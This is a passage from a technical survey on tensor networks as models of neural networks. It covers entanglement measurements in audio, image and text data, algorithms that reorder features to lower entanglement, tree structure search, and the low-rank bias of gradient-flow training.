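Corollary 1 does not cover training, and entanglement also does not capture some structure that matters to real networks. Suppose the features are binary and one-hot, and we flip the bits at the same randomly chosen half of the positions in every example. The flips only reorder the rows and columns of each matricization, so every singular value stays the same. A tree with separate weights at each position can undo the flips in its first layer, but a convolutional network with shared weights cannot, because the same pattern looks different in different places. Alexander and colleagues note that translation invariance, the property that a pattern keeps its meaning when it moves, is outside their theory and may help networks generalize.

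The "no free lunch" theorems approach generalization from the opposite direction, by averaging over all possible targets. For ordinary classification, the average error of any learner that has seen t of the possible inputs is at least

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{t}{\text{number of inputs}}\Big).$$

A learner that has seen 15 of the 16 entries in the four-feature table has an average error of at least 1/32, since it can only guess the last entry.

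Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *No-Free-Lunch Theories for Tensor-Network Machine Learning Models*, prove a version in which the inputs are random matrix product states. The target is an arbitrary unitary matrix, meaning a complex matrix that preserves the length of every vector. The learner reproduces the target on all training inputs, and the theorem gives a lower limit on its average error on new ones. For four sites with two values each and inputs of width 2, the formula gives these limits:

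| Independent training inputs, out of 16 | Lower limit on the average error |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.32 |
| 14 | 0.16 |

Wu and colleagues trained such models on four and five sites. Larger training sets gave lower average errors, as the theorem predicts. The width in their formula describes the input states and does not restrict the learner, which they assume can fit any target. Their theorem therefore does not describe how a narrow network's inductive bias helps or hurts on ordinary labelled data.

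Chen and colleagues cite the result to warn against treating the equivalence between tensor networks and neural networks as a sign of universality. They conclude that the benefits depend on matching the network's shape and rank limits to the structure of the data.

The entanglement condition implies that such a match is rare among all possible tasks. If 1,024 binary features are uniformly distributed and a coin toss decides each input's label, the average entanglement between the two halves of the features is at least 354.2, within 0.7 of the maximum. At least 99.7 percent of all possible labellings therefore exceed 78.8, the threshold above which a tree of width 1,024 cannot fit the data tensor to within 0.1. The no-free-lunch average gives each of these labellings the same weight as one that follows a simple rule.

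## Measuring entanglement in real datasets

The entanglement condition concerns a tensor far too large to store. If a recording has 4,096 samples and each becomes a vector of length 2, the matrix that relates the first half of the recording to the second has 2^2048 rows and as many columns. Martyn and colleagues showed how to compute the entanglement of such a matrix exactly if it is built from a moderate number of examples. Alexander and colleagues used this method to measure entanglement in audio and images.

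### The Gram-matrix method

The data tensor of M examples is an average of M outer products. For a given partition, let a_m be the outer product of example m's feature vectors on one side and b_m the outer product of those on the other side. The matricized tensor is then

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}y_m\,a_m b_m^{\top}.$$

The vectors a_m and b_m are too long to write down, but their inner products are easy to compute, because the inner product of two outer products is the product of the feature-by-feature inner products. The M-by-M table of inner products within a set of M vectors is called its *Gram matrix*. It gives the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, and the singular values depend only on these. The computation has four steps.

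1. Compute two Gram matrices, one for each side of the partition, with the labels included in the first:
$$G_{ij}=y_iy_j\prod_{n\in K}\langle x^i_n,x^j_n\rangle,\qquad G'_{ij}=\prod_{n\notin K}\langle x^i_n,x^j_n\rangle .$$
2. Find their eigendecompositions, G = U S Uᵀ and G′ = U′ S′ U′ᵀ, where S and S′ are diagonal.
3. Form the M-by-M matrix Q = S^{1/2} Uᵀ U′ S′^{1/2}.
4. Compute the singular values of Q, scale their squares to add up to 1, and take the entropy.

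This works because the huge matrix A with columns y_m a_m equals P S^{1/2} Uᵀ, where P has orthonormal columns. The matrix B with columns b_m has the same form, with P′, S′ and U′, so the matricized tensor is P Q P′ᵀ / M. Multiplying by P and P′ᵀ does not change the singular values, and the factor 1/M disappears when we normalize them.

For M examples with N features of length D, measuring the entanglement across one partition takes time on the order of DNM² + M³, which grows much faster with the number of examples than with the number of features. Alexander and colleagues had 5,610 training recordings and measured batches of 500. With all the recordings, the matrix decompositions would have taken about 1,400 times as long.

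With only two examples, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and let a be the inner product of the two examples on one side of the partition and b the inner product on the other. The squared singular values are proportional to

$$(1+a)(1+b)\ \text{and}\ (1-a)(1-b)\quad\text{for equal labels},$$
$$(1-a)(1+b)\ \text{and}\ (1+a)(1-b)\quad\text{for opposite labels}.$$

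These formulas show why reordering the features can raise the entanglement. Suppose two recordings differ only in their first half, so a = 0.25 and b = 1. One singular value is then zero, and so is the entanglement. If a shuffle spreads the differences evenly over both halves, a and b both become 0.5. The entanglement rises to 0.33 if the labels are equal and to 0.69, the maximum for two examples, if they are opposite.

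### What a sample can hide

The entanglement measured on a batch of M examples cannot exceed ln M, which is about 6.2 for 500 examples. Convy and colleagues point out that measurements often come close to this limit whatever the data, because encoded examples with many features are almost perpendicular to each other.

Entanglement measured on a sample can be misleading. In the earlier dataset, whose right half copies 20 coin flips from its left half, the population data tensor has an entanglement of 13.9 between the halves. If the right half instead contains 20 fresh flips, the entanglement is 0. A sample of 500 examples almost always gives about 6.2 in both cases, because hardly any two examples share a pattern of 20 flips.

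The measured entanglement also depends on how the features are encoded. Martyn and colleagues turn a pixel value x between 0 (white) and 1 (black) into the vector (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)), which makes white and black perpendicular. Alexander and colleagues use (sin(πθx), cos(πθx)) with θ = 0.085, which puts the vectors for 0 and 1 only 15 degrees apart. If two examples differ by 0.3 in each of 256 features, their inner product over those features is about 10⁻¹³ in the first encoding and 0.44 in the second. The same data can therefore have entanglement at the ceiling in one encoding and well below it in the other.

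Two datasets can therefore be meaningfully compared only if both are measured with the same number of examples, the same encoding and similar partitions. Even then, datasets whose measured entanglement is close to the ceiling look alike, even if they come from different populations. Alexander and colleagues avoid most of these problems by comparing a dataset with reordered copies of itself.

### Shuffled recordings and photographs

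Alexander and colleagues' audio experiment uses Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single words. The task is to tell "yes" from all the other words. They resampled each recording to 4,096 values and balanced the two classes, which left 5,610 recordings for training, 846 for validation and 838 for testing.

They then repeatedly swapped the positions of two randomly chosen features, applying the same swaps to every recording. This rearranges the data without losing any information. The number of swaps ran from 0 to 4,000 in steps of 250, with ten random seeds at each step. About 12 percent of the positions have been swapped at least once after 250 swaps, and about 86 percent after 4,000, so even the most shuffled recordings keep some of their original order.

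At each step they measured the entanglement of two batches of 500 training recordings and averaged it over the 125 canonical partitions, out of 8,189 in the whole tree, whose blocks contain between 64 and 2,048 features. They trained three networks on the same data: a convolutional network designed for raw audio, the state-space model S4, and a local attention model in which each position attends only to a small window around it.

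As the number of swaps grew, the average entanglement rose and the test accuracy of all three networks fell substantially. Alexander and colleagues found the same pattern with grayscale images from CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell airplanes from other objects. In that experiment, they averaged the entanglement over quadrants and 8-by-8 squares, and trained a small convolutional network and adapted versions of two standard ones, VGG16 and MobileNet V2.

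A harder version of the audio task shows how much a network can lose. In this version, networks had to recognize every word in the collection from recordings of 2,048 values, using a fifth of the data:

| Network | Accuracy in the original order | Accuracy in a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.8% | 5.5% |
| S4 | 69.6% | 9.4% |
| Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% |

Guessing among the 35 words would give about 3 percent.

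These experiments are good evidence that the theory predicts the right direction of effect for networks it does not strictly cover. Three different designs lost accuracy on exactly the rearrangements that raised the entanglement. The experiments are much weaker evidence that entanglement causes the loss, because the number of swaps affects both entanglement and accuracy and also changes much else about the data. Shuffled audio is no longer smooth, and a sound in it changes shape if it starts slightly later. Networks that share weights across positions depend on both properties, and neither is part of the theorem.

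A simpler statistic explains the results about as well. Alexander and colleagues added up the absolute correlations between pairs of features on opposite sides of each partition. Across the shuffled audio datasets, this sum had a correlation of 0.974 with the entanglement. The experiment does not show which of the two affects the networks' performance.

It also does not test the theorem's thresholds. For a measurement on a sample, Alexander and colleagues prove that the suboptimality exceeds 0.1 if the entanglement across some canonical partition is above ln R + 0.3 ln D_K + 1.1. This threshold is 15.1 for a block of 64 features and a tree of width 2, and it rises with block size and tree width. All these values are above the ceiling for a batch of 500, so no shuffling could have met the condition. A tree of width 500 could represent each batch's data tensor exactly, in any order of the features.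 Averaging over partitions also departs from the theorem, whose condition for a bad fit requires only one partition with high entanglement.

A different kind of shuffle could separate entanglement from the other effects. If we swap the two halves of any block in the tree, every canonical partition still divides the features into the same two groups, so the entanglements do not change. With 4,096 features, these swaps produce 2^4095 orders, and a tree without weight sharing can fit the data equally well in all of them. If a convolutional network lost accuracy on these orders too, entanglement across the canonical partitions could not be the cause.

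### Handwritten digits

Martyn and colleagues found that the sum of the encoded MNIST images of one digit is far too entangled to approximate with a chain of width 120, although a chain of that width classifies the images well. They summed between 10 and 1,280 images, and a good approximation needed a width close to the number of images. The roughly 6,000 training images of one digit would therefore require a width of about 6,000.

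We can learn little about handwriting from the nearly equal singular values behind this result, because almost any collection of varied images would give them in an encoding that makes white and black perpendicular. Shuffling the pixels would hardly change them. Smaller regions are more informative. A 3-by-3 square of pixels has only 512 dimensions, so the encoded images overlap, and with many images the singular values fall steeply, from about 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹.

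Martyn and colleagues also averaged the entanglement over all squares of a given size in the middle of the image. It grew slightly faster than the square's perimeter, which is close to an area law, and then levelled off just below the logarithm of the number of images. The levelling off comes from the limited number of images, so the measurement does not show how entanglement grows for larger squares.

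The sum of images was a reasonable classifier on both training and test images, but the trained chain classified them with much less entanglement. To see how little entanglement is enough, Martyn and colleagues trained the block networks mentioned earlier, which allow no entanglement between separate square blocks of pixels. For each category, the network computes a number for every block and multiplies these numbers together, so each block adds its own term to the logarithm of the category's score. With blocks of one pixel, the network has no entanglement.

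| Block size | MNIST, training | MNIST, test | Fashion-MNIST, training | Fashion-MNIST, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
| 2 × 2 | 99.97% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| 3 × 3 | 99.93% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 86.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 99.98% | 95.4% | 94.9% | 87.3% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. On both datasets, most of the gain in test accuracy came from moving from single pixels to 2-by-2 blocks. A variant with a chain inside each block overfitted less and, with 4-by-4 blocks and a width of 6, reached 96.2 percent on the MNIST test images. Widening the chain to 18 lowered test accuracy to 94.6 percent.

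It is unclear whether entanglement between blocks would help on new images. The chain of width 120 links distant pixels and reached 99.03 percent accuracy on the MNIST test images, but its designers also used a different loss function and shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, a chain from an earlier study reached 88 percent, less than a percentage point above the best block network. Martyn and colleagues suspect that a better training method would improve their block networks.

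Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Entanglement-guided architectures of machine learning by quantum tensor network*, measured the entanglement of single sites and of larger parts in tensor representations of images. They treated it as a sign of which parts of the data are important and used it to choose the architecture of a matrix product state, which made the network more efficient.

### Mutual information in images

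Convy and colleagues avoid the ceiling of ln M by measuring mutual information in the original data instead of entanglement in the encoded data. They show that, for orthogonal inputs, mutual information gives a lower bound on the entanglement a tensor network needs, so it is a guide to which networks could model the images themselves.

Convy and colleagues estimate the mutual information by training a neural network to tell real examples from mixed ones. A mixed example combines the features on one side of the partition from one image with the features on the other side from another image. If the two sides are independent, the two kinds of example are indistinguishable. The stronger the dependence, the better the network can separate them, and the average log-odds it assigns to the real examples being real estimates the mutual information. They used a fully connected network so that the estimator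 would not itself favour nearby pixels, and checked it on artificial Gaussian data with 784 variables, for which they could calculate the true mutual information.

They then measured the mutual information between a square in the centre of an image and the pixels around it. In Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, the mutual information grew in proportion to the square's side length, as an area law predicts. They found no clear pattern of this kind in MNIST.

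In *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021) found an area law in MNIST after moving each digit to a random position. The margins of the original images are always blank, so they share no information with other pixels, which distorts the measurement. They also measured the mutual information between the top and bottom of the image. Under an area law, this should stay constant as the dividing line moves, because the line's length stays the same. It leveled off in the middle of the image for the shifted MNIST digits, but never for Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, although the results for central squares in those datasets still looked like an area law. Lu and colleagues conclude that the mutual information in more realistic images may grow faster than an area law allows.

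Lu and colleagues measured mutual information in the images with three kinds of estimator and rescaled some of the results to a common height, so their curves show how it grows but not its absolute size.

Even data that follow an area law can require a very wide tree tensor network. A single edge connects a quadrant of the image to the rest of the tree, and in a tree of width R that edge supports an entanglement of at most ln R, however large the quadrant is. If the image doubles in height and width and the area law continues to hold, the information shared across the quadrant's border doubles. A tree that models the distribution of images would then need to square its width, for example from 100 to 10,000. Both groups therefore suggest PEPS, a tensor network shaped like a two-dimensional grid, in which a longer border cuts more edges. But computing an entry of the large tensor exactly is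 intractable for large grids in the worst case.

### Text

Alexander and colleagues did not measure entanglement in text. They note that the best networks for text are not locally connected and suggest finding out which partitions of a text have low entanglement.

Lu and colleagues had already measured mutual information in WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million words. They represented each word by a list of 50 numbers that places words with similar meanings close together, and they took passages of 50, 100 and 200 words. For short opening stretches of L words, the mutual information with the rest of the passage grew as

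$$L^{0.82}.$$

This is close to a volume law, which is growth in proportion to L. For longer stretches, the curve was close to L(L_max − L), where L_max is the length of the passage. We would expect this curve if every word were equally related to every other word, regardless of distance. Two estimators gave almost identical results.

A chain of fixed width cannot match this growth. Doubling the stretch multiplies its mutual information with the rest by 2^0.82, or 1.77, and the width the chain needs grows exponentially with the mutual information. If a width of 100 were just enough for a stretch of 10 words, 20 words would need about 3,400 and 40 words about 1.7 million. A tree does little better, because its entanglement grows only with the logarithm of the length. Self-attention fits the curve better, since the simplified Transformer analysed earlier has the same rank limit for every split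 into equal groups, regardless of where the words in each group are.

Earlier work by linguists and physicists on correlations between words does not imply this result. Henry Lin and Max Tegmark had observed that the correlation between two characters in a text falls off as a power of the distance between them, and explained this with a tree-like model of language. Lu and colleagues point out that mutual information in such a model grows only logarithmically, which contradicts their own measurements.

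Lu and colleagues use a toy model to show that slowly decaying correlations do not determine how mutual information grows with length L. In the model, each word has exactly one partner, at distance d with probability proportional to d^{−α}. The mutual information across a cut is the number of pairs the cut separates, which grows as L^{2−α} for α between 1 and 2. An α of 1.18 reproduces the measured exponent, while an α of 2 gives logarithmic growth. Correlations follow a power law in both cases, so only a measurement on whole stretches of text can distinguish them.

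The measurements cover passages of at most 200 words, and the dataset contains only about 10,000 separate passages of that length. Convy and colleagues warn that sample size can also cap estimates of mutual information. Such a cap would flatten the curves, so it is unlikely to have produced the steep growth. Lu and colleagues expect that the pattern may change in texts much longer than the distance over which words are related.

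None of these estimates uses labels. Mutual information between parts of the input measures what a network must represent to generate text or images, and a classifier can ignore most of it. In 2017, Ya-Hui Zhang proposed studying instead the entanglement of the target function, which assigns a label to each image. The difference can be large for text. By these measurements, a chain is the wrong shape for modelling text, but the multiplicative recurrent network of Khrulkov and colleagues, which computes a chain, correctly labelled 83 percent of film reviews as positive or negative.

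## Rearranging features to suit the network

Rearranging a dataset's features can lower its entanglement across the canonical partitions, just as shuffling them can raise it. Alexander and colleagues use this to preprocess data. They search for a feature order with low entanglement across those partitions, apply it to every example, and train an ordinary network on the rearranged data.

### A search from the top down

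The search follows the tree from its root. It divides all N features into two equal groups with as little entanglement between them as possible, and assigns one group to the first half of the positions and the other to the second half. It then divides each group in half, choosing the halves whose entanglement with all the other features is lowest on average, and continues until every group holds one feature. The search is greedy because it never revisits a division.

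Making each division exactly would take far too much computation. There are 3 ways to split 4 features into equal halves, 6,435 for 16 and about 3 × 10^614 for 2,048. Each candidate split needs its own entanglement measurement, and Alexander and colleagues know of no method that avoids this computation.

They therefore replace entanglement with a sum of correlations. For a group K of features, the substitute is

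$$S(K)=\sum_{n\in K,\;n'\notin K}|p_{nn'}| ,$$

where p is the Pearson correlation between two features, or a generalization of it if the features are vectors. The correlations depend only on pairs of features, so a program can compute them once and reuse them at every step. For 2,048 features there are about 2.1 million.

With this substitute, each division becomes a standard problem about graphs. Draw a vertex for every feature and join each pair by an edge with weight |p|. If we divide a block B into halves K and K′, then

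$$\tfrac12\big[S(K)+S(K')\big]=\sum_{n\in K,\;n'\in K'}|p_{nn'}|+\tfrac12 S(B).$$

A pair with one feature in each half counts in both S(K) and S(K′). A pair with one feature in B and the other outside it counts in only one of them, whichever half the first feature joins. The last term is therefore the same for every division, and the best division is the one into equal halves with the least total weight between them. Finding it is the *minimum balanced cut* problem, which is NP-hard, but programs can find good approximate solutions even for large graphs. Alexander and colleagues used METIS, which merges vertices into a much smaller graph, divides that graph, and improves the division as it undoes the merges.

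### The four features by hand

In the swapped version of the four-feature task, the label is +1 when feature 1 equals feature 3 and feature 2 equals feature 4. Suppose first that the two labels are equally common and that all inputs with the same label are equally likely. Features 1 and 3 are equal in every positive example and in a third of the negative ones, so they agree in two thirds of all examples and their correlation is 1/3. The same holds for features 2 and 4, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.

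The table compares this dataset with the earlier version, in which all 16 inputs are equally likely.

| Split | Balanced labels: entanglement | Balanced labels: summed correlations | Equally likely inputs: entanglement | Equally likely inputs: summed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} against {3,4} | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0 |
| {1,3} against {2,4} | 0.38 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| {1,4} against {2,3} | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0 |

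With balanced labels, both measures give the division {1,3} and {2,4}. The remaining divisions only separate single features, so the new order is 1, 3, 2, 4. Matching features are now adjacent, and a tree of width 2 can represent the data tensor exactly.

When all inputs are equally likely, entanglement still favours the right split, but the correlations used as a substitute for it are tied across three splits. The features are then independent of one another and connected only through the label, which the correlations ignore. The substitute can therefore miss any structure that appears only in how the label depends on the features.

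In real recordings and images, neighbouring features are strongly correlated, so a complete tie is unlikely. Alexander and colleagues have no proof that the substitute agrees with entanglement. The two have a correlation of 0.974 on shuffled audio, but this is weaker support than it looks because it was measured across copies of one dataset with different amounts of shuffling, whereas the algorithm has to rank many possible splits of the same dataset.

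### Shuffled recordings and images

To test the method, Alexander and colleagues randomly shuffled the features of Speech Commands and checked how much of the lost accuracy the algorithm could restore. They computed the new order from the training recordings and applied it to the test recordings.

They compared it with an earlier method, IGTD (Image Generator for Tabular Data), which Zhu, Brettin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Converting tabular data into images for deep learning with convolutional neural networks*. IGTD ranks all pairs of features by how much their values differ across the examples, and all pairs of pixels by their distance in an image. It then repeatedly swaps the positions of two features to make the rankings match more closely, so that similar features end up at nearby pixels. Zhu and colleagues used it to turn the activity of 2,500 genes in cancer cells into 50-by-50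 images, from which a convolutional network predicted how the cells respond to drugs. Alexander and colleagues adapted IGTD to sequences.

| Network | Original order | Random order | After the algorithm | After IGTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| S4 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% | 7.0% |

The algorithm clearly beat IGTD, but it restored only 34 percent of the lost accuracy for S4, 23 percent for the convolutional network and 13 percent for local attention.

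The results were much better on recordings with 50,000 features, where the convolutional network rose from 15.0 to 65.6 percent and S4 from 18.2 to 82.2 percent. These features form 1.25 billion pairs, so Alexander and colleagues first removed most of the graph's edges with a method that approximately preserves the weight of every cut.

The two audio experiments differ in more than the number of features. The larger one used all the recordings instead of a fifth of them, and a differently designed convolutional network. It also stretched each recording from 16,000 values to 50,000, while the smaller one compressed each recording to 2,048. Stretching adds no information, but it makes neighbouring values almost equal, which probably makes it much easier to tell which features belong together. Alexander and colleagues do not report accuracy in the original order for the larger experiment, so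 it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the algorithm recovered.

For images, each step divides a block into four equal groups instead of two, to match a tree whose nodes each join four squares. On shuffled CIFAR-10 images, rearrangement improved a convolutional network's accuracy only from 35.1 to 38.2 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for IGTD.

### What the order leaves undetermined

Alexander and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to structure outside their theory, such as translation invariance. The algorithm cannot restore this structure because swapping the two halves of any block leaves the entanglement under every canonical partition unchanged. Even a perfect search could not distinguish the original order from the many others that such swaps produce.

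With eight features, for instance, the orders 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 and 6 5 7 8 2 1 3 4 are equivalent for the tree. But a convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, and in the second order a rising tone would rise in some places and fall in others. To recover the original order, the algorithm would also have to choose how to orient each block, for example by matching features at the block borders.

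### Tables

Tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of unrelated measurements, often has no natural order of features, so any order that helps is a gain. Alexander and colleagues tested three standard datasets in a random order and after each method:

| Dataset | Network | Random order | After the algorithm | After IGTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | Convolutional network | 82.5% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| | S4 | 86.4% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
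| | Local attention | 79.2% | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| semeion | Convolutional network | 77.7% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| | S4 | 82.5% | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| | Local attention | 60.9% | 78.0% | 67.8% |
| isolet | Convolutional network | 91.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| | S4 | 92.3% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| | Local attention | 82.0% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The algorithm helped in all nine cases and beat IGTD in eight, although several of the differences are within the variation between runs. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, did better than all of these networks, with 96 percent on dna, 91 percent on semeion and 95.2 percent on isolet. Each of its decisions tests one feature, so the order of the features does not affect its results. Alexander and colleagues suggest their method is most useful for tables with very many features, where fully connected networks become impractical.

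Two of these datasets, semeion and dna, also have a natural order that the random baseline destroys. Semeion contains small images of handwritten digits, and dna contains stretches of genetic sequence. They are therefore more like the shuffled audio than like a table of unrelated measurements.

### Choosing an order by accuracy

A more direct approach is to try different orders and keep those that make a network more accurate. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (Kutscher, Chan et al., 2025) applies this to networks that read an image as a sequence of patches. The method gives every patch a score, adds random noise, and sorts the patches by the result. While the network trains, reinforcement learning uses the same images to adjust the scores in favor of orders that lower the classification error. Compared with the usual row-by-row order, this improved accuracy by up to 3.01 percent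 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and by up to 13.35 percent on satellite images.

A Transformer with full attention reached about 37.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet in each of six fixed orders, including column by column and a spiral, as we would expect from a network that treats all positions alike. The order mattered for three designs that need less computation than full attention. Transformer-XL, which processes a sequence in segments, gained 1.92 percent from the column order and lost 6.43 percent from the spiral.

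No order was best for every network and dataset. This limits methods that use only the data, including the entanglement search, because they give every network the same order. Kutscher and colleagues also start their search from the order that is hardest to compress, reasoning that a network may learn too little from neighbouring patches that resemble each other, whereas the entanglement search puts related features together. The two experiments are hard to compare because one starts from sensible orders of whole patches and the other from a complete shuffle of single values.

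### Fitting the tree to the data

A designer can also leave the features in place and change the tree. If the tree stays balanced and binary, the two approaches are equivalent, since moving feature 3 next to feature 1 has the same effect as attaching both to the same node. But a search over trees can include lopsided trees, nodes that join more than two branches, and edges with different widths.

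*Tensor Network Structure Search Via Canonical Dimension Tree Enumeration* (2025) defines structure search as finding the smallest tensor network that reproduces a given tensor to within a given error. Choosing the best tree is also NP-hard, so practical methods use shortcuts much like those of Alexander and colleagues.

*Multivariate quantum state preparation with optimized tensor networks* (Sims-Goh, Cincio and colleagues, 2026) divides the features from the top down using a measure of pairwise dependence, but does not require equal groups. The method was tested on four correlated normal variables, each written with ten binary digits, which gives a tensor with 40 axes. The tree it found needed 58 times fewer numbers than a chain and was slightly more accurate. A comb-shaped tree chosen in advance needed 23 times fewer numbers than the chain. The comparison covers only one randomly drawn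 distribution.

One of their measures, the quantum mutual information, adds the entanglement of each of two features with everything else, then subtracts the entanglement of the pair with everything else. For the data tensor of the four-feature task with equally likely inputs, it is 0.69 for the matching pairs (1 with 3 and 2 with 4) and 0 for all other pairs. Because the data tensor includes the labels, this measure identifies the split that the correlations miss.

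Other methods improve an existing tree piece by piece. *Plastic tensor networks for interpretable generative modeling* (2025) describes a tree that changes shape while it learns a probability distribution. Four branches meet at each inner edge and can be paired in three ways. The method trains all three pairings and keeps the one with the least mutual information across the edge. *TTNOpt* (2025), a software package, makes similar local changes guided by entanglement. Sims-Goh and colleagues point out that such methods need a workable network to start from, and finding one may be impossible if the starting shape is a chain and the data suit a very different tree.

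*Hierarchical Search of Tree Tensor Networks for High-Dimensional Data* (Guo, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiST, which repeatedly picks a small part of the tree, groups its axes using the entropy of the singular values, and tries every possible tree for the few groups that remain. HiST can also split a long axis into shorter ones. On simulations of physical systems, it usually compressed the data 2.5 to 100 times more than a chain or a balanced tree.

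The largest gains came from splitting axes. In one simulation of radiation, the solver had flattened a 500-by-500 grid into a single axis with 250,000 positions. At an early time step, HiST replaced the solver's chain with a tree that needed 4,590 times fewer numbers. Standard compression, which narrows the chain's edges but keeps its shape, reduced the count by a factor of 5.8, and HiST achieved almost no compression when it could not split that axis. In another test, a model of a nuclear reactor with eight materials, much of the advantage came from not fixing the tree in advance. HiST shrank the starting chain up to 100-fold, and a version that grouped and split axes at random reached 80-fold. The fixed chain and balanced tree stayed below 20-fold and 10-fold, respectively.

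A tree that fits the training data also needs to fit new data. Guo and colleagues tested this by using the tree from one tensor to compress related ones. On ten samples of simulated fluid flow, the compression was nearly always within 2 percent of what a new search achieved. Trees from the early stages of a second radiation simulation worked poorly on later stages, after the pattern of radiation had changed.

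These searches minimize the size of a network that reproduces a tensor. None of these tests measures classification accuracy. A classifier does not have to reproduce its data tensor, so the smallest tree for that tensor may not be the best one for predicting labels. An irregular tree also has no natural counterpart to a convolution, because branches of different shapes cannot all share the same weights.

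## What gradient training prefers among the functions a network can express

A wide enough tree can fill the missing entry of the four-feature table with any number, so the result depends on how training moves the weights. Theorists have found that in matrix products, CP decompositions and trees, large terms grow much faster than small ones, so training tends to fit the data with a few large terms, which means low rank.

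The analyses idealize training by replacing gradient descent with *gradient flow*, its limit for infinitely small steps, and by starting the weights close to zero. They also use networks wide enough to represent any tensor, so any tendency towards low rank must come from training.

### Singular values of a matrix

Suppose a matrix W is a product of L matrices, W = W₁W₂⋯W_L, and gradient flow adjusts the factors to reduce a loss ℒ(W). This is a neural network with L layers and no nonlinear functions. Gradient flow keeps the difference between W_lᵀW_l and W_{l+1}W_{l+1}ᵀ constant for each pair of neighbouring factors. If the weights start near zero, these differences start small and stay small, so theorists usually assume that they are exactly zero. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022), in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, restate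 a 2019 result of Sanjeev Arora and colleagues for this case. Each singular value σ of W follows

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=L\,\sigma^{\,2-2/L}\,g,\qquad g=\langle-\nabla\mathcal L(W),\,u v^{\top}\rangle ,$$

where u and v are its singular vectors. The number g is the rate at which the loss falls as this singular value increases. The other factor depends on the singular value's own size. With two layers the exponent is 1, so growth is proportional to size, as with compound interest. With three layers it is 4/3, and small singular values lag even further behind.

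Suppose a two-layer network fits a completely known matrix with singular values 2 and 1 under a squared loss. If the singular vectors are already aligned with the target, g is the target value minus σ, and the equation has an exact solution. When both singular values start at 0.001, the first reaches 99 percent of its target at time 3.0, when the second has reached 31 percent of its own. When both start at 10⁻⁶, the second has reached only 1.4 percent at the same point, so W is close to a rank-1 matrix for a while.

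Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, solve the symmetric version of this problem exactly and reach the same conclusion, that the singular values separate in time and that the separation weakens as the initial weights get larger. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives conditions on the target under which such low-rank intervals exist, and proves that they persist under small changes to the target.

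If the whole matrix is known, the low rank is temporary, because training eventually learns every singular value. The low rank can last if some entries are missing, because once a few large terms fit the known entries, the gradient vanishes and the small terms stop growing.

### Components of a tensor

Each component of a CP decomposition is an outer product of N vectors and corresponds to one channel of the shallow circuit. The norm σ of a component is the product of its vectors' norms. *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) derives an equation for how σ grows.

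1. Gradient flow changes the squared norms of all N vectors in a component at the same rate, 2σg. The differences between them therefore never change.
2. If the vectors start with equal norms, each norm stays equal to σ^{1/N}.
3. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N}\,g ,$$

where g is again the rate at which the loss falls as the component grows.

If the initial norms differ slightly, the equation holds approximately.

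For a tensor of order 3, dividing both sides by 3σ^{4/3} shows that σ^{−1/3} falls at the rate g. If two components always have the same g, the difference between their values of σ^{−1/3} stays constant. Suppose their sizes start at 0.001 and 0.0005, where σ^{−1/3} is 10 and 12.6. When the first component reaches 1, its σ^{−1/3} is 1, so the second's is 3.6 and its size is 0.021. In a two-layer matrix factorization, by contrast, equal g multiplies both singular values by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant.

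| Initial sizes of the two terms | Second term when the first reaches 1, two-layer matrix | Second term when the first reaches 1, order-3 tensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

A small random lead at initialization therefore matters much more for tensors than for two-layer matrix factorizations, and it matters more the closer the weights start to zero.

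Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, work out the whole course of training when the target is a tensor of order 3 or more that is a sum of mutually orthogonal outer products. For each pair of a model component and a target term, they calculate when the component would become large by learning that term if nothing else interfered. This time depends on the size of the term and on the random initial weights. As the initial weights approach zero, training matches components to terms in order of these times, skipping any pair whose component or term is already matched, and the loss falls in steps, one for each term.

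The order of learning is partly random. Even terms of equal size are learned one at a time, and if the model has fewer components than the target has terms, it may not learn the largest ones. Training still produces a sequence of low-rank tensors, but they are not necessarily the best approximations of the target at their rank. The result covers training on complete data, so it does not address accuracy on unseen entries. Small initial weights also make training slow. For order-3 tensors, the training time is inversely proportional to the scale of the initial weights.

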